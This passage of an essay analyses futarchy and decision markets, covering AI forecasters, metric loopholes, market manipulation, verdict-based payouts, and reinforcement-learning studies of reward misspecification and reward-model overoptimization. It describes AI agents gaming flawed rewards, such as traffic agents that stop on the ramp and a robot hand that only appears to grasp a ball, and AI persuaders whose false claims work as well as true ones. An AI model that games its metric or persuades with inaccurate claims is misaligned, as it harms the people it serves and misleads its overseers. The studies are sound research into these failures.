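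The argument's weak point is that it assumes the link between good years and festivals instead of deriving it from what traders would do. Suppose trading is about to close and everyone still thinks a strong and a weak economy equally likely. Income would average $63,000 with the festival and $64,000 without it. If the prices stand at 65.4 with the festival and 61.6 without it, a trader can profit by selling the festival contract and buying the other until the order of the prices reverses. The assumed link holds only if adopting the festival would reveal information the prices don't already reflect. In Galanis's hardest markets, a lot of private information never reached the price, so with mediocre AI traders this bias might be larger than efficient-market theory allows.

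More accurate forecasters can therefore help by knowing more about the economy before the decision, which leaves less for the decision to reveal. In the council's case, the festival's price would fall below the alternative's only once traders were about 95% sure that the economy was strong. Better predictions of what happens in festival years wouldn't help.

Randomization removes the bias even when traders know little. Hanson proposes that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. A commenter pointed out that, for this to work fully, the bets would probably have to pay out only in those random cases. Traders would then tie up their money in bets that nearly always end in a refund. The Manifold newsletter raises the same difficulty for ordinary conditional markets, where half the bets may be cancelled and the money could have earned 4% in a savings account.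 AI reduces the labour of forecasting, but traders still forgo interest on the money they tie up.

### Trials and policies without precedent

A bet on a randomized trial avoids the problem because it can pay out on the difference between people who received a treatment and people who didn't. If the city opened the evening college in a random half of its districts, traders could bet directly on the college's effect.

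*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes a similar attempt on a very small scale. Its author opened markets on randomized self-experiments, ran two of the experiments (on a time-management method and on vitamin D), and scored the prices against the results. The author calls the resulting estimate very bad statistical practice and chose it partly for the title. Two results from one person can't show whether traders predict effects well.

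A language model asked to predict the results of published trials may have already read them. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this reason for doubting claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on past events. It cites research in which telling models to pretend they didn't know an outcome left a 52% gap in their Brier scores. A convincing test would use trials that nobody has reported yet, or a model whose training ended before the trials began.

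Policies without precedent are even harder to forecast, and they are where overshoot and loopholes cause damage. The questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction sites come closest to testing this, since many concern one-off events. However, Dominus found that about half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd was already nearly certain of the answers. The city's contracts also pay after five years, whereas the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

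Successful AI forecasters also seem to rely more on past cases than others do. Metaculus surveyed entrants to its autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasters. About a third of the prize winners had their programs look up similar questions that had already been resolved, and none of the other respondents did. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. Unlike a bus route, a plan to redraw the city boundary has hardly any base rates, although a model that reads the contract closely might spot the trick without them.

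This suggests that AI forecasters will improve first on familiar proposals, so calibrated traders would keep discounting the strange ones heavily. That order would be safer for the city. But this inference rests on a survey of 39 people about other kinds of question, and a general improvement in reasoning could reverse the order.

### More markets

The best entrants in that tournament spent about $1.40 per question on computing. At that rate, a city could forecast the results of 1,000 proposals for $1,400, and updating every forecast weekly for a year would cost about $73,000. By comparison, Optimism needed 430 people to price 22 projects.

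Human traders mostly bet on questions that interest many people, such as a presidential election, and few will study a proposal to move a bus depot. Cheap AI traders would make the biggest difference for these small, local decisions. They would also have the least information about them, because much of what matters about a depot is known to drivers and residents but isn't in any document that a program could find.

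Lower forecasting costs can reduce welfare even if no single forecast becomes more accurate, because a city may then consider more proposals, which increases the chance of overshoot and of including a proposal that exploits a loophole. The city could avoid this by keeping the list of proposals short and spending the savings on several independent forecasts for each one.

### Traders with the same blind spots

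Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only if the errors differ. If k traders' errors have the same variance σ² and any two of them have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is

σ² · [c + (1 − c)/k].

With ten traders, a correlation of 0.2 leaves 28% of the original variance, and a correlation of 0.8 leaves 82%. Adding a million more copies of the same model could only reduce that 82% to 80%.

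According to the survey *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts, and two of the strongest teams included xAI's Grok among their models partly because its errors differed from the others'. The survey also reports that 34 of the 39 entrants used a leading model, which limits variety because only a few companies make those models. Human traders won't necessarily add variety, because many of them now consult the same models.

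Copies of one model may all overestimate the same project, so their errors can change the ranking, unlike the errors common to every project at Optimism.

In the earlier example of a loophole that also fails on the metric, the promoter claims a gain of 10 and the true value is −5. Suppose that each trader has a 30% chance of believing the promoter and that the price is the average of ten traders' estimates. The best ordinary proposal in a list of 1,000 scores about 3.2, so the loophole wins if at least six traders believe the promoter. That happens about 5% of the time with ten independent traders and 30% of the time with ten copies of one model, although each copy is exactly as accurate as each independent trader and would get the same score on any benchmark.

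A promoter could also make things worse by testing drafts on the same model the traders use until one got a favorable forecast. Fooling ten unrelated forecasters at once would be harder. When a loophole really would raise the metric, residents can be protected if all the traders miss it, but the city can't choose which tricks they will overlook.

### Which errors are shrinking

AI forecasters have improved most clearly on short-range questions about public events, going from well behind superforecasters to about level with them. If that skill carries over to predicting the ordinary effects of familiar policies, it removes the kind of noise that lowered welfare in the loophole example.

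Better forecasting doesn't remove the gap between conditional and causal estimates, which depends on when the city decides, who knows what at that moment and whether it randomizes. Errors shared by copies of a model will also persist for as long as traders rely on the same few systems. Scores from ForecastBench and Metaculus don't measure two things that matter a great deal to the city: how well AI forecasters rank proposals by their effects, and how much less accurate they are on the strangest proposals than on the rest. That drop in accuracy determines how soon they would start to find loopholes that work. A city could measure it by scoring forecasts of unusual pilot schemes separately from forecasts of routine ones.

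## Whether traders are paid to predict the metric or people's later judgement

A trader who finds a loophole that raises reported income makes money by betting on it, because her contract pays as much for a statistical trick as for higher wages. Suppose the council must choose between two bills. An apprenticeship bill would raise median household income by $2,000, all of it in wages. A housing bill would raise it by $1,000 by helping people move closer to better jobs, but one of its clauses would also register every lodger as a member of the landlord's household. The clause would make nobody richer, but it would raise the median by a further $3,000 by merging many poor one-person households into better-off ones.

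If we count only the real gains as welfare, the apprenticeships are worth 2 and the housing bill 1, in thousands of dollars. On the metric they score 2 and 4. The rough estimates in the table have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $2,000 for each bill.

| Do traders know about the clause? | Other estimates | Chance that the housing bill wins | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
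| No | Rough | 36% | 1.64 |
| No | Exact | 0% | 2.00 |
| Yes | Rough | 76% | 1.24 |
| Yes | Exact | 100% | 1.00 |

More exact estimates help residents while traders overlook the clause, but make the worse bill more certain to win once traders know about it.

Suppose median income would otherwise be $60,000, and the housing contract trades at $61 because nobody has read the clause. A trader who reads it can buy at $61 and collect $64 if the bill passes. She earns $3 for showing the city that the bill will score well, but nothing for explaining why. If she did explain, the council might remove the clause, and she would lose her profit.

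The city could appoint an auditor to strike out such clauses. A commenter on Hanson's *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* objects that whoever polices proposals becomes the true decision-maker, and that written rules give no protection once someone finds a gap in them. The commenter is right about rules but overstates the auditor's power. If the auditor can reject bills but not propose them, the market still ranks the bills that remain.

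Traders can also tamper with a measure directly, which is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart. In April 2026, French police were investigating possible tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport (Allyn, 2026, *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*). Prediction markets used the sensor's readings to settle temperature bets. The readings had spiked on two evenings, and one account made $21,000, according to The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike*. If someone did heat the sensor, a forecaster who knew about the plan would have predicted the official temperature better than any meteorologist without knowing more about the weather.

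### Why price manipulators are a different problem

Much of the debate about manipulation concerns people who push the price away from an accurate forecast of the metric. A developer who wants his scheme adopted might buy its contracts at a loss because the scheme is worth more to him than the money he loses.

Hanson argues that people like this developer make prices more accurate. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compares them to traders who bet at random. Their bets carry no information about the outcome, so anyone who has studied the policy can expect to win money from them, which attracts better-informed traders. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a manipulator who wants the price to reach a target that other traders don't know exactly. The average target doesn't affect prices, but more uncertainty about the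 target can raise average accuracy because it makes informed trading more profitable.

Suppose traders think the developer is equally likely to leave the price alone or push it up by 4. They cancel out the average push by subtracting 2 from whatever price they see. The price is then 2 too high if he pushed it and 2 too low if he didn't, and in both cases an informed trader can profit by correcting it. Hanson accepts that a manipulator who is keener than others suspect can move a particular price. His claim is about the average over all the cases traders might face, and he says it isn't an absolute guarantee.

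A field experiment suggests that small markets are slow to correct a price that someone has deliberately pushed up or down. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone in 817 markets on Manifold. Other traders undid part of each push, mostly within a week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with a matching market on another site, were harder to move. A smaller follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave similar results.

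These findings don't refute Hanson and Oprea's model, because its traders know that a manipulator may be present, while the traders on Manifold had little reason to suspect random bets from economists. But a small change in price can decide a close contest, such as the one for fifth place at Optimism. Cheap AI traders that watched every market would probably reverse such changes sooner.

None of this protects the metric. When the developer pushes the price away from the metric, he creates a forecast error, P − M, that other traders can profit by removing. But when the housing bill's author inserts the lodger clause, the metric itself rises, so a price of 64 is correct and anyone who bets against it loses money. If would-be price manipulators attract better-informed traders, as Hanson expects, those traders will also price in the clause's effect on the metric more reliably.

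### Paying on a later verdict

More accurate forecasting could reduce proxy damage if the city paid traders to predict something closer to welfare. One candidate is informed people's opinion of a policy after they have seen its results.

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor, proposed this in his 2008 book *Predictocracy*. Legislators would still vote on bills, but their votes would only settle bets. Decisions would follow the market's prediction of what people would later think of them. In Hanson's summary, traders forecast the verdict of a randomly chosen legislator at some future date. The city could ask a randomly chosen panel member, five years after a policy began, how many thousands of dollars it had been worth to the average household. A panel member who understood the lodger clause would rate the housing bill at 1, so accurate traders would price it at 1 and the city would choose the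 apprenticeships.

Abramowicz prefers verdicts to an official measure mainly because judges can weigh things that are hard to measure and can assess decisions too small to show up in national statistics. People who wait in a bus shelter can say whether it was worth building, even though it won't detectably change median income. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he worries that, except for enormous decisions, estimates of an official welfare measure will be too noisy for anyone to rely on the difference between two conditional prices.

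He also expects less political pressure on the judges, because they give their verdict after the policy is in place. Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book in *Predictocracy (part 1)* (2008), describes this argument but doubts it. Interest groups could promise in advance to lobby the judges, though keeping the promise would cost them money without changing the policy. The reviewer thinks the judge will in many cases effectively belong to the interest group.

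In his reply to Abramowicz, Hanson objected that voters with little expertise and weak motives misjudge past policies nearly as easily as future ones. He therefore expected futarchy to add only slightly to errors about values and to remove far more errors about consequences. He wasn't worried about small decisions, because a futarchy could authorise markets on people's later verdicts wherever those worked better. Abramowicz answered that the same noise might prevent a futarchy from identifying those cases.

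The judges' mistakes affect the price more when traders can foresee them. Nobody knows which panel member the city will draw, so the price reflects the average verdict, and one member's dislike of buses barely changes it. A mistake that most members share stays in the price. If nearly everyone underrates replacing lead pipes because people don't notice the illnesses it prevents, accurate traders will price the project too low. Better forecasting removes the judges' random errors from the price but reproduces their shared errors more exactly.

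Hanson also argues for an explicit measure because judgements about single cases contain errors, and the larger those errors are, the simpler the formula fitted to them should be. For example, people may care too little about clean air when they judge a popular road and too much when they judge a park. A formula that gives clean air the same value in every case would remove this inconsistency, while a market in which traders predict people's judgements would reproduce it.

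Abramowicz considers a case where one market predicts that a policy will raise the official measure and another predicts that people will later call the policy a mistake. He would tentatively guess that traders in the second market had seen something the measure leaves out. He says Hanson would guess that they expected the judges to overlook a real benefit. The housing bill fits Abramowicz's guess and the lead pipes fit Hanson's, so whether to pay traders to predict the metric or the later judgement depends on which kind of policy is more common on the city's list.

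In 2008 neither side had much evidence. In the Overcoming Bias post *Deliberation in Prediction Markets*, Hanson complained that no models, experiments or field trials supported Abramowicz's designs. Abramowicz replied that he had given a mathematical account of one of them.

### Distilled human judgement and a trial with five films

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, later proposed a cheaper version called "distilled human judgement". A community starts with a trusted but slow and expensive way of judging. Traders predict what the judges would conclude about every case, the judges then study a small random sample, and only the bets on that sample pay out. Buterin expects AI to make such markets practical. In his 2024 essay, which Coinlive reposted as *From prediction markets to info finance*, he argues that experienced people won't do detailed research to win a few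 hundred dollars, but AI traders could supply fairly good information in a market with only $10 of trading.

If a panel needed a week to study each of 1,000 proposals, it would take about 19 years to judge them all. Judging a random 20 would take 20 weeks, and traders would still have a reason to price all 1,000 carefully. The city would also learn sooner how good its forecasters are, because the panel can judge a proposal that the city never adopts. Random sampling avoids the bias in the festival example, where the council's choice revealed something about the economy. But a panel that judges a proposal in advance lacks the hindsight that Abramowicz wanted. Its verdict is another forecast, so the panel can miss the same side effects as everyone else.

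Kleros, which runs a blockchain system for settling disputes, tried the idea in March 2026 and reported the results in *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026). The judge was its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege. For each of 16 films, traders predicted the percentile he would give it among all the films he had rated on the website Criticker. Many of the 113 participants received $25 or $50 in trading credit. After about four weeks, Lesaege watched and rated five of the films.

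| Film | Why he watched it | His rating | Market | ChatGPT without memory | ChatGPT used with Lesaege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | Top three prices | 27 | 71 | 90 | 30 |
| Alien | Top three prices | 23 | 70 | 88 | 55 |
| Bacurau | Top three prices | 30 | 67 | 83 | 55 |
| Judge Dredd | Random draw | 37 | 54 | 45 | 57 |
| Demolition Man | His own choice | 76 | 61 | 69 | 61 |

The market missed Lesaege's ratings by 32 points on average, and Criticker's estimates missed by 38. Kleros reports that ChatGPT with only public information missed by about 42 across three runs, though the estimates in the table give 39. Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which had a memory of his tastes and past ratings, missed by 19.

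Five films are too few to support Kleros's claim that the market's lead over Criticker is "a real signal, not noise". The market was closer on three and Criticker on two. Answering 50 every time would have given an error of only 22, far smaller than the market's and close to that of the account with memory.

The ranking matters more for a decision market, and the market's average error there was 2.4 places, the largest possible for five films. But a random order would do equally badly one time in six, and the films Kleros picked weren't a fair test of the forecasts. Three were chosen because their prices were the highest, so those prices were likely to be too high (the optimizer's curse). Only *Judge Dredd* was drawn at random, and the market's forecast for it was off by 17.

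Lesaege suggested another reason for the high prices. He is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, so an ordinary film ends up low among his ratings. A trader who overlooked this would have overpriced most of the films. Lesaege also published the three highest prices before he watched those films, so he knew how the crowd expected him to rate them. A city panel should give its verdicts without seeing the prices.

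ChatGPT's average error fell by more than half when it had access to the judge's history, so knowledge of the judge may matter more than general ability. Lesaege chose the candidate films for the second round himself. Kleros also plans to use these markets for grants, with traders predicting performance indicators, which brings back the problem of an official metric.

### Policies that persuade the judges

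A forecaster who knows the judges well can predict both which policies will help people and which will merely please the judges. People promoting the policies can then try to change the judges' minds.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is across four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised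 the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume, as it wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

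Hanson granted in 2008 that speculators in Abramowicz's system would have strong incentives to persuade voters. This might help if they taught voters the facts, but a trader who has bet on a high rating profits from any argument that raises it, true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that false arguments would work about as well as true ones, at least on people who hear one side for a quarter of an hour. A panel would have more time and could hear opposing advocates, but the study tested neither condition.

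The effect of AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation when the council adopts a policy would therefore hardly change a verdict five years later. Promoters would have to repeat the campaign or run it just before the verdict. The city could make that harder by drawing the judge from a large pool at the last moment.

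Suppose a third bill would build a stadium that is worth $500 to the average household and raises income by the same amount, but the bill's promoters will run an excellent campaign before the panel meets.

| Bill | Welfare | Reported income | Panel's later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Housing | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Stadium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

If traders forecast income perfectly, the city adopts the housing bill. If the city pays them on the panel's rating instead, welfare rises from 1 to 2 when only the first two bills are on the list. When the stadium is also on the list, welfare falls to 0.5. Traders who overlooked the campaign would have priced the stadium at 0.5, and the city would have adopted the apprenticeships.

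### Waiting for the verdict

Delaying the panel's rating allows more facts to emerge and the effects of persuasion to fade, but it also gives traders less reason to correct wrong prices. Suppose a contract on the rating costs 60 cents and a trader's research shows that it is worth 66, so she expects to gain 10%. If the rating is five years away, a savings account at 4% would earn her 22% in that time, so she leaves the price uncorrected. If the rating were one year away, she would bet, because the account would earn only 4%.

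The problem disappears if the market pays interest on the money it holds. Buterin has complained that most major prediction markets don't, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson answers doubts about long horizons by pointing out that every way of choosing policy has to estimate distant consequences. But a council member can think about the next fifteen years without locking up savings. Five-year bets on income also lock up money, so delay counts against paying traders on people's later judgement only if the judges need longer than the statisticians who measure income.

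### When the closer measure wins

In the base model, the chosen policy's expected welfare was proportional to ρ·r, the metric's correlation with welfare times the traders' accuracy. The same formula applies to verdicts, so paying on them instead of income raises welfare if ρ·r is higher for verdicts. Suppose income has ρ = 0.6 and the panel's rating has ρ = 0.9, with 100 proposals:

| Target of the bets | ρ | Accuracy (r) | Winner's welfare | Proxy damage |
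|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Panel's rating | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Panel's rating | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.18 |
| Panel's rating | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.03 | 0.23 |

If traders predict the panel's verdicts with an accuracy of 0.5, the city should keep betting on income, even though betting on verdicts would cause much less proxy damage. Above 0.6, verdicts are the better choice. AI forecasters could therefore reduce proxy damage by making a measure that is close to the city's real goal, but hard to predict, predictable enough to use. Improving only the income forecasts would have the opposite effect, because it would raise the accuracy at which verdicts become the better choice.

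These figures also assume that higher-rated policies are better for residents, all the way up to the highest rating on the list. Predicting the panel's ratings accurately can't guarantee that. If the top ratings go mostly to policies with the best campaigns, welfare falls above some rating, just as it can above some level of income, and better forecasts can again lead to choosing policies past that point.

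The city could also run both markets and score each policy by the lower of its two prices. With perfect forecasters, the apprenticeships would score 2, the housing bill 1 and the stadium 0.5, so the apprenticeships, the best bill, would win. To exploit this rule, a promoter would need a bill that both inflated reported income and won over the panel. The rule would still undervalue replacing the lead pipes if the panel overlooked the benefits, however much the work eventually raised incomes.

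## Experiments on stronger or better-informed optimizers of a flawed measure

The examples so far use invented cities and bills, so their results are only as realistic as their assumptions. Experiments can show what happens when an actual system gets better at pursuing a flawed measure. Most of the relevant experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers train the agent on a flawed reward, which corresponds to the metric, and separately track the reward they care about, which corresponds to welfare. Because they write both formulas, they can measure welfare exactly, unlike a city.

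### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations and trained agents of different sizes on them. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. Larger agents produced lower welfare in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. Because the results are old and the agents were tiny next to current language models, they are better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often today's systems fail.

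| Simulation | Flaw in the metric | Welfare as agents grew |
|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No fall |
| Highway traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| Highway traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Abrupt fall |
| Highway traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID restrictions | Too little weight on health | No fall |
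| COVID restrictions | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Arcade game | Too little weight on smooth flying | No fall |
| Arcade game | Penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

The abrupt falls typically came when larger agents found a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that need to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges at 40 miles an hour and slows the others from 60 to 55, the average speed is 54. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 57, but that car never finishes its trip.

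This looks more like the discovery of a loophole than a gradual bend in the welfare curve. A city that improved its forecasters step by step might see welfare rise at every step until the forecasters found the loophole.

In the arcade game, the metric rewarded staying alive and penalized shooting, while welfare was the ordinary game score. Larger agents shot less but survived much longer, and scored well because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. Strong optimization was harmless here because the easiest way to raise the metric also raised welfare. Training length mattered as well as agent size. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the reward that undervalued smooth flying, welfare rose at first and then fell.

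The insulin case depends on an odd choice of goal. The metric was a patient's health risk, and "welfare" was the expected cost of treatment to someone short of money. Larger agents made dangerously low blood sugar less likely but used more insulin. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost 32 cents, so avoiding one visit would save enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger agents' treatment still cost more overall, but many patients would have preferred it.

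Harm occurred even when the metric and welfare were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs, both for an agent early in training and for the agent with the highest metric. It was usually lower for the highest-metric agent but still high, and it was negative in only one of the settings they tested. They found no harm where the metric and welfare were very highly correlated. Harm despite a positive correlation fits the earlier parabola, where perfect forecasts could overshoot even with a correlation of 0.92.

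They also tested whether a program could spot harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50%. An auditor who judged proposals only by how unusual they looked could also struggle to spot harmful ones.

### More testing in a simulated epidemic

Making an agent larger changes how well it searches for policies, whereas better traders give a city better information. One of Pan and colleagues' tests changed only the agent's information.

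The agent in the COVID simulation sets restrictions for a simulated population modeled on data from Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results but not the true number of infections, and can tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions on a five-stage scale. The metric includes infections and the severity of the restrictions. Welfare also includes the political damage from the restrictions. Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing so the agent could follow the epidemic more accurately. The agent's score on the metric stayed about the same, and welfare tended to fall slightly.

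Of these experiments, this one comes closest to replacing a decision market's traders with better forecasters, because the tests, like forecasts, give the decision-maker information about something that affects the metric. The metric excludes the political cost no matter how many people take a test.

The result doesn't match the overshoot model because the metric hardly moved. The agent must have reached a similar score by a more politically damaging route.

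Pan and colleagues describe such a route when they compare agents of different sizes. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This early action kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it might provoke unrest. More testing could make the same early action possible, though Pan and colleagues don't describe how the agents' behavior changed when testing increased.

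Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose late restrictions cause losses of 6 from infections, 4 from disruption and 1 from public anger, which the metric omits. The metric is then −10 and welfare is −11. Early restrictions cause losses of 5, 4.9 and 3, for a metric of −9.9 and welfare of −12.9. An agent with few tests can't tell when to act early, but with more tests it can, and acting early raises the metric by 0.1 while lowering welfare by 1.9.

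The evidence for harm is still thin. Pan and colleagues describe the fall in welfare as slight and show its size only in a plot. The fall could be due to chance, because when several policies score about equally well on the metric, small random differences in training can determine which one the agent adopts, and welfare can vary between them. A related test makes this explanation a little less likely, because the metric again stayed about the same and welfare fell when traffic agents could control their cars more finely.

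Someone could also reject the definition of welfare. A health official, for example, might think early restrictions were right even if they angered people. The agent makes a new decision every day, so it can correct a mistake within the week, while a city that builds a freight hub can't correct one that quickly.

### How much the flawed measure cost

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reran three of these simulations, with some changes, and added a game in which a robot waters tomatoes. In each, they trained one agent on the metric and another on welfare. The difference in welfare that the two agents achieved is close to proxy damage as defined here, because the agents used the same learning method and differed only in their training objective. Laidlaw and colleagues also evaluated an ordinary policy, such as a standard model of human driving, which can serve as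 the status quo.

| Simulation | Ordinary policy | Agent trained on metric | Agent trained on welfare | Proxy damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 56.45 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 26.92 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 555.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 6.19 |

The figures are medians of five runs, and each row has its own units. The insulin metric prioritized saving money and welfare was the patient's health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. Every agent trained on the metric did worse on welfare than the ordinary policy, although metric and welfare correlated positively under that policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose simulations already known for this kind of failure, so the failures in all four don't show how common it is.

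Their main theorem gives a guarantee that we can apply to a decision market. Let ρ be the correlation between metric and welfare among ordinary policies, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

gain in welfare ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in metric − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the chosen policies depart from ordinary ones. If a city with perfect forecasts picks the top scorer from N random proposals, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The right-hand side is then positive only if ρ is high enough:

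| Proposals (N) | Gain in metric | χ² | Lowest ρ that guarantees a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 499 | 0.99 |

Above these values, the winner is better on average than a random proposal, whatever the shape of the welfare curve. Below them, the outcome depends on the shape. With 100 proposals, picking the winner brought a large gain when the curve was a straight line with ρ = 0.6, but left the city worse off than choosing at random when it was the sharpest parabola, with ρ = 0.82. A city that knows only the correlation should therefore keep its list of proposals short.

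Laidlaw and colleagues used the theorem to design penalties for straying from the ordinary policy. The best penalty achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over the ordinary policy in traffic and 86% in insulin dosing, but only 21% in the epidemic. They report results for whichever penalty strength gave the highest welfare. A city could choose the strength that way only if it could measure welfare, and then traders could bet on welfare directly instead of on a proxy.

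### Picking the best of many answers

Experiments with language models more closely resemble choosing from a long list of proposals. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how welfare changes as a system selects more strongly on a score. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used its preferences to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote many answers, and they selected the one that a smaller reward model scored highest.

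The answers correspond to proposals in a decision market, the small model's score to the metric, and the large model's score to welfare. Forecasts are perfect because the system reads each answer's metric directly. The experiment varies the number of answers and the quality of the metric, but not forecast accuracy.

When the system picked the best of n answers, welfare rose and fell along the curve already mentioned,

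d · (α − β·d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

When the system instead trained the language model to score highly, the formula was d · (α − β · ln d). The values of α and β were different, and d² measured how far the trained model had moved from the original. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using lists of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for lists of up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two coefficients to types of Goodhart's law. The metric rises roughly in proportion to d, with a slope greater than α. The paper attributes that difference to regressional Goodhart, the part of the winning answer's score that comes from luck. It attributes β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection finds answers unlike those the small model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data,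 the small model might keep favoring length after length had stopped helping. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the causes. The researchers didn't expect any adversarial Goodhart, because their models, from the GPT-3 family, were too weak for it.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so welfare peaked later and higher. When the system picks from a list of answers, welfare peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With the made-up values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, welfare peaks at 0.8 when the list has about 150 answers. Halving β doubles the peak to 1.6, but reaching it takes about 24 million answers, so a system with a list of ordinary length would never reach it.

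Larger reward models delay the point at which further optimization starts to do harm, but this doesn't imply that better AI traders would too. A larger reward model corresponds to a better metric, while better traders only predict the existing metric more accurately.

The analogy changes if the city pays traders to predict a panel's later verdict, as Abramowicz proposed. The small reward model then corresponds to the trader and the large one to the panel. The results are encouraging in that case, because small models that better predicted the large model's scores led to choices that scored higher on the large model. But the experiment doesn't measure whether the large model's scores were right, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

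They also tried a stronger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It started out better and had less to gain from the selection, but its welfare peaked at almost the same distance and fell short of the metric by about as much. Pan and colleagues' larger agents, by contrast, often did more harm. Two sizes of language model are too few to establish that strength is harmless, but the comparison suggests that a stronger system doesn't always exploit a flawed score further.

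### Where the turn comes

Karwowski and colleagues (2023) explain why welfare rises and then falls in some environments and not others. They represent each policy as a point in a region whose flat sides are the limits of what the agent can do. The agent starts inside the region and moves in the direction that raises the metric fastest. Welfare also rises if that direction is less than a right angle away from the direction that raises welfare fastest. When the agent reaches a side, it turns and follows the side in whatever direction still raises the metric, and welfare may fall from then on.

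Suppose a city can add at most one unit of evening classes and three units of night freight. Each unit of either adds $1,000 to median income. A unit of classes is worth $2,000 to the average household, while a unit of freight costs it $1,000 in lost sleep and dirty air.

| Stage | Classes | Freight | Income gain | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Classes run out | 1 | 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
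| Everything built | 1 | 3 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |

To raise income, the city first expands classes and freight equally, and welfare rises. Once it has no more classes to add, it can raise income only with freight, and welfare falls. The effects of classes and freight stay the same throughout, so a survey of residents during the first stage would show a steady gain and no sign of the later fall.

The turn is less likely when the metric and welfare point in nearly the same direction. Stronger optimization makes it more likely because the agent runs into more sides. Karwowski and colleagues also report milder failures in agents that gave little weight to the future.

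These agents know exactly how their environments work, so they differ in how strictly they choose the best action, not in how well they predict its consequences. Noisy prices in a decision market also make the choice less strict, but unintentionally.

### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

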